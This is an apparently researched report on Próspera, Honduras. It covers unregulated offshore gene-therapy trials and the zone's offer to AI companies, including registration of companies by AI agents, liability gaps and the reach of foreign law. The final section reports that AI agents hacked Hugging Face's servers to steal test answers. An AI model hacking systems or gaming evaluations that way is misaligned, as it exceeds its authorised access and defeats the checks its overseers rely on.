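Both trials are open-label, so everyone knows which treatment is being given, and neither has a control group. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*, participants in the combined trial are tested in the United States and travel abroad, beyond the FDA's jurisdiction, for an injection into abdominal fat. Cognitive test results could be misleading here because people usually do better the second time they take a test. The combined trial also can't show which gene was responsible for any improvement.

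The location of the injections is uncertain. Davis first planned a klotho trial in Próspera for early 2025, then said it would move to the Bahamas, which had passed a law for longevity treatments. The registry nevertheless lists GARM as a site for the combined trial. According to DecenTrialz's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*, the Austin site was recruiting in January 2026, but GARM was not yet.

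Minicircle has promised to put anonymised data in a public repository once it publishes, which would improve on the first trial. But at the end of June 2026 it had published no klotho results and had already opened a waiting list for customers. The BioNews article *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reported that Minicircle would offer the therapy that year in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama. Earlier in June, GARM had held a "Klotho Longevity Residency" for 22 attendees at another Roatán resort, which GARM (2026) advertised in a press release as an extraordinary success.

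Davis has taken klotho himself. He told The New Republic that he had episodes of dizziness and that time seemed to pass more slowly, but that both effects had mostly gone away by May 2025. He also thought his immune system felt stronger.

### Vitalia and Infinita

Much of the zone's reputation for longevity research comes from Vitalia, a pop-up city where people live and work together for some weeks or months. Niklas Anzinger, a German with a background in venture capital, and Laurence Ion, a longevity investor, founded it in October 2023 under the motto "Make Death Optional". The first gathering opened around the start of 2024, and a summer programme followed in July. Visitors included Johnson and Balaji Srinivasan, who wrote *The Network State*, a book about founding new countries online.

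A New Republic reporter spent part of that July in Próspera and found few scientists and no medical research to observe. Most of the people she met worked in technology, finance or cryptocurrency. When a scorpion stung someone one evening, the group had to find medical care outside Próspera because no doctor in the zone could treat the sting. Próspera hopes to host first-in-human trials, which ordinarily need emergency care nearby.

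Vitalia ended in January 2025 when its founders parted ways. Ion went to San Francisco to start a similar project, while Anzinger stayed and renamed the community Infinita City, intending it to be permanent. By March it had co-working floors and a café in Duna, the zone's residential tower, and was building a basic outpatient clinic. Hardly any trials had followed, and GARM confirmed that only two studies had finished: Minicircle's follistatin trial and one by a newer company, Unlimited Bio.

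Anzinger blamed politics, saying that investors were reluctant to fund clinics and laboratories in the zone after the Supreme Court's ruling the previous September. Rich Lee, a biohacker who had moved to Próspera around that time, said friends who hoped to open a gene-therapy clinic backed off after the ruling. But some visitors had scientific reasons for not working there. Ethan Perlstein, who runs a rare-disease company, decided against it because he thought the FDA would not accept the data.

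### Other ventures

Unlimited Bio grew out of Vitalia. Its co-founder Ivan Morgunov visited in early 2024 and incorporated the company that April. It sells a plasmid carrying the gene for VEGF, a protein that promotes new blood vessels. GARM injects the plasmid into customers' scalps for hair growth or their limbs for muscle. Russia approved the plasmid in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs, and Morgunov credits that approval with getting it onto the market in Próspera within six months. This account comes from *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025), published in Pharmaceutical Technology. Even if Próspera recognises Russian approvals, the Russian approval doesn't cover hair growth, so that use presumably needs another legal basis.

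The company's first trial was "patient-funded", meaning participants paid. To find out how they had fared, Morgunov considered offering cash back to those who returned after six months, or asking them to send photographs of their heads. People who felt no benefit may be less likely to respond, so the results would tend to overstate the benefit.

Morgunov then planned to combine VEGF with follistatin in healthy people over 45, starting in January 2026 and reporting results by April. Seppo Ylä-Herttuala, who has studied VEGF for decades at the University of Eastern Finland, warned that injections into the heart had caused dangerous swelling and that VEGF could cause blindness if it reached the eye. Unlimited Bio replied that a plasmid injected into muscle acts mostly at the injection site, and that studies of more than 200 patients, some lasting five years, had found no significant increase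 in such complications. Those findings only partly apply to the planned combination, because the patients had diseased leg arteries and were not also taking follistatin.

The company has also tested VEGF on one half of its chief executive's scalp and a placebo on the other. The test had only one subject, but it did include a control, which Minicircle's three trials lack.

Symbiont Labs, run by a former emergency nurse who goes by Cassox, makes magnets and payment chips and implants them under the skin. In 2024 it worked from a makeshift laboratory in the zone's beach club. Cassox pointed out that implants are less risky than gene therapy in that they can be removed.

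The best-known company to associate itself with the zone is Merck KGaA, the German drug and chemicals group, which is separate from the American Merck. In July 2026 Honduras Próspera and a Merck KGaA subsidiary agreed to promote biotechnology and life-science projects in the zone, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the deal mentions no sum of money, laboratory or trial, and an agreement to promote projects need not oblige either side to pay for one. The deal associates Próspera with a respectable company, but it isn't evidence that Merck KGaA will test drugs there.

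### Should such trials go ahead?

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, whose book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* influenced Anzinger, argues that if competent adults may refuse a treatment even when refusing is bad for them, as doctors already accept, they should also be free to take one that no regulator has approved. She adds that slow approval kills people who would have lived had a drug arrived sooner, and that the public rarely notices those deaths. Anzinger would let companies sell a treatment once they have shown it is safe, and establish later whether it works.

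Unlimited Bio concedes that a trial of 10 to 15 people can't settle long-term safety, but says that the effect of a really powerful treatment will be obvious in a handful of patients, as insulin's was. This is partly right, but insulin's effect was obvious because untreated patients with severe diabetes reliably died. Healthy people's muscle and hair vary with exercise, season and much else, so a small trial without controls would miss all but very large effects, and might miss those too.

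Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that regulation is the main obstacle. The FDA lets a company choose the patients, the dose and the disease. If the company can't show a benefit under conditions it chose, he asks why anyone should expect one elsewhere. Y. Tony Yang, a health-policy professor at George Washington University, is a little more sympathetic and thinks zones like Próspera could produce useful early safety evidence, provided somebody oversees the work rigorously.

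The argument from consent is most convincing for the founders and their friends, who knew how little had been tested. It is weaker for a customer who reads a claim of 11 years of rejuvenation but can't examine the data behind it or question participants who have signed non-disclosure agreements. The argument from faster learning also depends on publication. Minicircle finished its first trial quickly, in a year, but two years later other scientists still had no peer-reviewed results to learn from.

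A company that funds its trials by charging participants will find it hard to run a control group, because few people would pay thousands of dollars for a placebo. It also has less reason to try, since a clear negative result would end its sales.

Delayed harm is the most serious objection, because a company's good intentions do little to solve it. Christopher Gyngell, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, points out that a patient whose body keeps producing an extra protein might develop serious problems only after about five years. By then the patient is at home, their doctor may never have heard of the injection, and the clinic's insurance pays only if the policy is still in force. Rational Vaccines, which Davis described to The New Republic as "kind of my favorite company in this space", ran an earlier offshore trial in 2016. It took 20 people with herpes to St Kitts for an experimental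 vaccine, and three of them later sued over side effects.

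## What Próspera offers AI firms, and what is known of them there

There is much less documentation of AI companies in Próspera than of gene-therapy companies. The zone tries to attract AI companies and has built a way for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to register companies. But its newsletters and promotional pages name no AI developer that works there.

Most claims about what Próspera offers AI firms come from Próspera's own people. *May in Próspera* (2026), an issue of the zone's newsletter, The Prosperity Press, reports that Erick Brimen presented the zone to leaders from Nvidia, Google and Dell at the SovAI Summit in El Salvador. It calls Roatán an increasingly important destination for developing AI-driven technologies but mentions no agreement with any of those companies. Trey Goff, Próspera's chief of staff, has discussed prosperity "in an age of AI and post-scarcity"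 on a podcast that The Prosperity Press promotes. One outside article, Startupbusiness' *Pròspera, a unique jurisdiction in the world*, suggests that the zone may be ideal for AI start-ups. It also advertises ProspIn, a firm that sells company registrations there, and acknowledges that a start-up's investors might have doubts about the location.

### Registering, hiring, testing and training

An AI firm "in Próspera" might only be registered there. Brimen counted 483 registered entities in March 2026, 140% more than a year earlier, but did not break them down by industry. Firms can register online within minutes, from $280. ProspIn promises to keep founders' identities out of public records, so an AI company could easily register without outsiders noticing. Registration is also a poor guide to where people work, since only 255 of the zone's 2,399 residents in March 2026 were physical residents.

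Neither Brimen's figures nor the newsletter identifies an AI developer with employees in the zone. There may well be some, since a few programmers in a co-working space would attract little attention. Próspera ZEDE requires 90% of "laborers" to be Honduran. It is unclear from its summary whether that includes professional staff, so a laboratory would have to check before bringing in foreign researchers.

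The best-documented test of an AI product in the zone is Próspera's own trial of using AI agents to register companies, which it demonstrated at a town hall in May 2026. An online start-up directory also mentions robots producing materials there, but it does not name a company or say whether the robots use AI.

Training or running a large model there would be a much bigger undertaking. Próspera's page for AI agents offers access to a company registry and does not mention chips or computing capacity. Publicity about the zone includes plans for data centres but does not name any model trained or run there.

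The podcast El hilo names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the people behind Próspera. But an article republished by IRTF Cleveland, a Central America solidarity group, cites The New York Times as reporting only that Honduras Próspera had raised about $120 million by 2024, partly from venture funds backed by Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. That would make Altman's stake indirect, and Startupbusiness does not include him in its list of main investors. None of these sources connects the money to AI work or to OpenAI.

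### Companies that an AI agent can form

Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* promises "legal personality, not personhood". An agent can apply through a public programming interface, and the registry creates a company for it to act through. Company formation is the only function open so far. In May 2026 Próspera was still "exploring" a fuller sandbox, or supervised trial, in which agents would pay taxes and gradually acquire more legal personality.

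On this description, the company becomes a legal person, as any company does, but the agent does not. What is new is that software can complete the paperwork. A human probably still has to be responsible for the company, because Próspera promises to apply its usual identity, ownership and sanctions checks. Frazee's *What is the Agreement of Coexistence?* lists a passport and an Interpol check among the entry requirements. Próspera does not explain who would be responsible for the company if that human later disappeared.

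Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, has a competing plan. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, describe it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The state would test a new type of company for AI agents in a sandbox. They argue that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured people a defined party to claim damages from. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a conflict of interest, since the official who would run the scheme wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building it. Próspera has much the same problem, because its promoter can block any council rule on agents and, according to Próspera, also supplies the zone's registries.

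Having a defined target to sue helps a victim only if the target has money and the victim can connect it to the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the first question after an accident will be which AI caused it, because AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. A company number may identify the account an agent used but not the copy that acted, and ProspIn's privacy service would make the people behind the company harder to find.

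The lawyer París rejects full legal personality for AI in *La propuesta de Milei de empresas sin humanos*, which discusses a similar proposal in Argentina. He calls it an abdication of law in the face of technology, because such entities have no conscience and cannot suffer. His objection applies more to what Próspera may add later than to registration by software.

A Próspera company also has a weakness that a Delaware company lacks, because the Honduran Supreme Court has declared the zone void. Próspera advertises "a registry authorities recognize", but a foreign bank or court might take the ruling seriously.

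### An AI developer under the zone's rules

Neither AI nor software is on Frazee's list of regulated industries. A company that sells a chatbot therefore needs no regulatory election, and if its carelessness causes a loss, it owes ordinary rather than triple damages under the common law code. Few jurisdictions have settled what counts as reasonable care for an AI agent, so the arbitrators would have few precedents.

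Próspera's minimum insurance requirement is only $20,000 and applies to full-time physical residents, including companies, so a firm that exists in the zone only online may need no cover. If such a firm's AI bookkeeping agent carelessly sent $200,000 of a client's money to the wrong account, the client could win in arbitration and still collect nothing if the firm had no assets. Residents can owe penalties of up to ten times the damage and legal costs for fraud and some other intentional wrongs. But if an AI agent deceived a customer without instructions, the arbitrators would first have to decide whether anyone had intended the deception.

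An AI product can still fall under stricter rules because of how it is used. Regulated industries include banking, medicine and the manufacture of computers, chips and medical devices. A guard robot with cameras would probably count as private security. Farming, building and food businesses come under the stricter rules only if they have at least ten workers or $1 million in annual revenue, so a four-person start-up that flew crop-spraying drones might be exempt. A clinic that left diagnosis to software would still be subject to the health rules, because Próspera applies them to anyone who used, or should have used, professional judgement.

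The zone appears to have no AI statute. Próspera ZEDE's index of statutes from 2018 to 2021 contains none, and no title in its later list of notices mentions AI, although several concern cryptocurrency and finance. Neither list includes a petition for an AI framework. The council may have adopted something for AI agents since then. A software company has little reason to petition, since the zone has no AI regulation for it to replace.

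### Foreign law still applies

Gene-therapy customers can fly to Roatán for an injection and then return home, but an AI company's customers mostly stay in their own countries, whose laws apply to what the company sells them.

Under Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and professional users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A Próspera company that ranked job applicants for an employer in Berlin would have to comply even if all its staff and servers were on Roatán. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU also needs a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

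European regulators would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no property in Europe. But the employer in Berlin has its own duties under the Act, which give it a reason to avoid a supplier that doesn't comply.

The zone has more to offer before a product goes on sale. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. A trial on Roatán would probably fall outside the Act entirely if its results stayed outside the EU. A developer could test a delivery robot there under Próspera's rules and deal with EU law only when it wanted European customers, though it might then have to repeat some of the tests to European standards.

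US export controls also apply in the zone, because they cover advanced AI chips even after the first sale. A Próspera company that lawfully bought Nvidia processors could still need a US licence to ship them on to China. Under US rules introduced in 2023, a company headquartered in China can need a licence even to receive such chips in a third country. Próspera's council cannot waive these requirements. Próspera already accepts US law in another area by checking entrants against the US sanctions list.

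### Electricity, hardware and data centres

Roatán could not power a large AI data centre without much more generating capacity. The island has its own small grid, with a capacity in the tens of megawatts. Estrategia & Negocios' *Proyecto de Data Center de IA en Costa Rica plantea retos* (2026) reports that a planned AI campus in Costa Rica could reach 200 megawatts. A company on the island could instead rent computing power abroad, which requires only a reliable internet connection. Its model would then run on servers in another country, under that country's law.

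The mainland has more room. CSIS's *Engines of Prosperity* puts a third of the zone's 1,000 acres there, about 135 hectares, while the Costa Rican campus would take up 42. Electricity may be harder to secure than land. Honduras is splitting its power sector in three, according to Cruz, so an investor can't yet know who would supply a large new customer or at what price.

So far, there is only a plan to promote investment in data centres at Satuyé, in La Ceiba. Pineda lists them among the projects that Próspera will pursue under its July 2026 agreement with the government, but names no company and gives no size or opening date. He objects that such growth would use water and energy that are already scarce.

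If someone did build one, running the servers would not be a regulated industry, but constructing the building and generating its electricity would be. Frazee's *Energy & Manufacturing Industry* explains that a company can elect regulation for a specific project, so a power plant could follow Texas rules while its owner's other plants followed Chile's. Drilling wells for cooling water would count as mining, which requires $3 million of insurance.

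The zone's disputed status is a bigger problem for a data centre than for a software company, which can register elsewhere in a day. The risks Próspera (2025) discloses to customers include expropriation and criminal prosecution. Even a zone with undisputed legal status can lose its advantages. La Nación's *Costa Rica atrae el interés de grandes centros de datos* reports that the Costa Rican trade ministry withdrew free-zone status from the developer of the 200-megawatt campus.

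US policy is another uncertainty. La Prensa's *Trump no permitirá que las empresas de EEUU construyan centros de datos* (2026), a wire story from 21 November, reported that President Trump would not let US companies build data centres abroad. His remark is not a regulation, but if his administration made it one, Satuyé would lose its most obvious investors.

### Freedom cities

Some people involved with Próspera have tried to bring the model to the United States, where power and chips are easier to obtain. In 2023 Trump promised a contest to design up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Good Authority's *You want to live in a Freedom City?* (2025) reported that supporters, including Próspera representatives, were drafting legislation and meeting members of the administration. They wanted the cities to be exempt from many state and federal laws. The Freedom Cities Coalition and the American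 Enterprise Institute, a think tank, were also campaigning for the idea.

In April 2025 the proposal had not gone beyond draft bills and meetings. An AI company in such a city would gain more from exemptions than one on Roatán, because Congress, unlike Próspera, can waive federal law. Good Authority also quotes Paul Romer, the economist who proposed charter cities, warning that Próspera is nowhere near a model for helping a country develop.

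### A test bed or a haven?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make a more cautious case for testing companies run by AI agents. They propose a supervised sandbox before the rules are settled, because lawmakers don't yet know how such companies will behave. They also note that earlier forms of company were controversial at first and then became common. Their argument supports Próspera only to the extent that someone independent monitors the experiment and publishes what goes wrong.

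Other governments now compete for the same developers. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* took effect in January 2026. El Salvador created the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial under a law to promote AI, and the agency issued *Resolución No. 0001/2025* (2025). A developer can therefore get special treatment for AI without taking on Próspera's legal risk.

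The law professor Lynn LoPucki made the case against havens in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that hardly any government could stop algorithms from controlling companies while others allowed it, because companies can move easily between jurisdictions and jurisdictions compete for their fees. He expected companies run by algorithms to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that a handful of US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. If LoPucki is right, an AI agent could get around such a ban by forming its company elsewhere.

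This argument is weaker for ordinary AI products, because a company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules wherever it registers. The laws where customers live do much less against an agent that commits fraud or breaks into computers. Pearson describes OpenAI agents that hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, but if the agents' only owner were a Próspera company with little money, it might have nobody worth suing. Próspera's ownership checks are meant to prevent this, but their value depends on how strictly the promoter, which wants more registrations, applies them.
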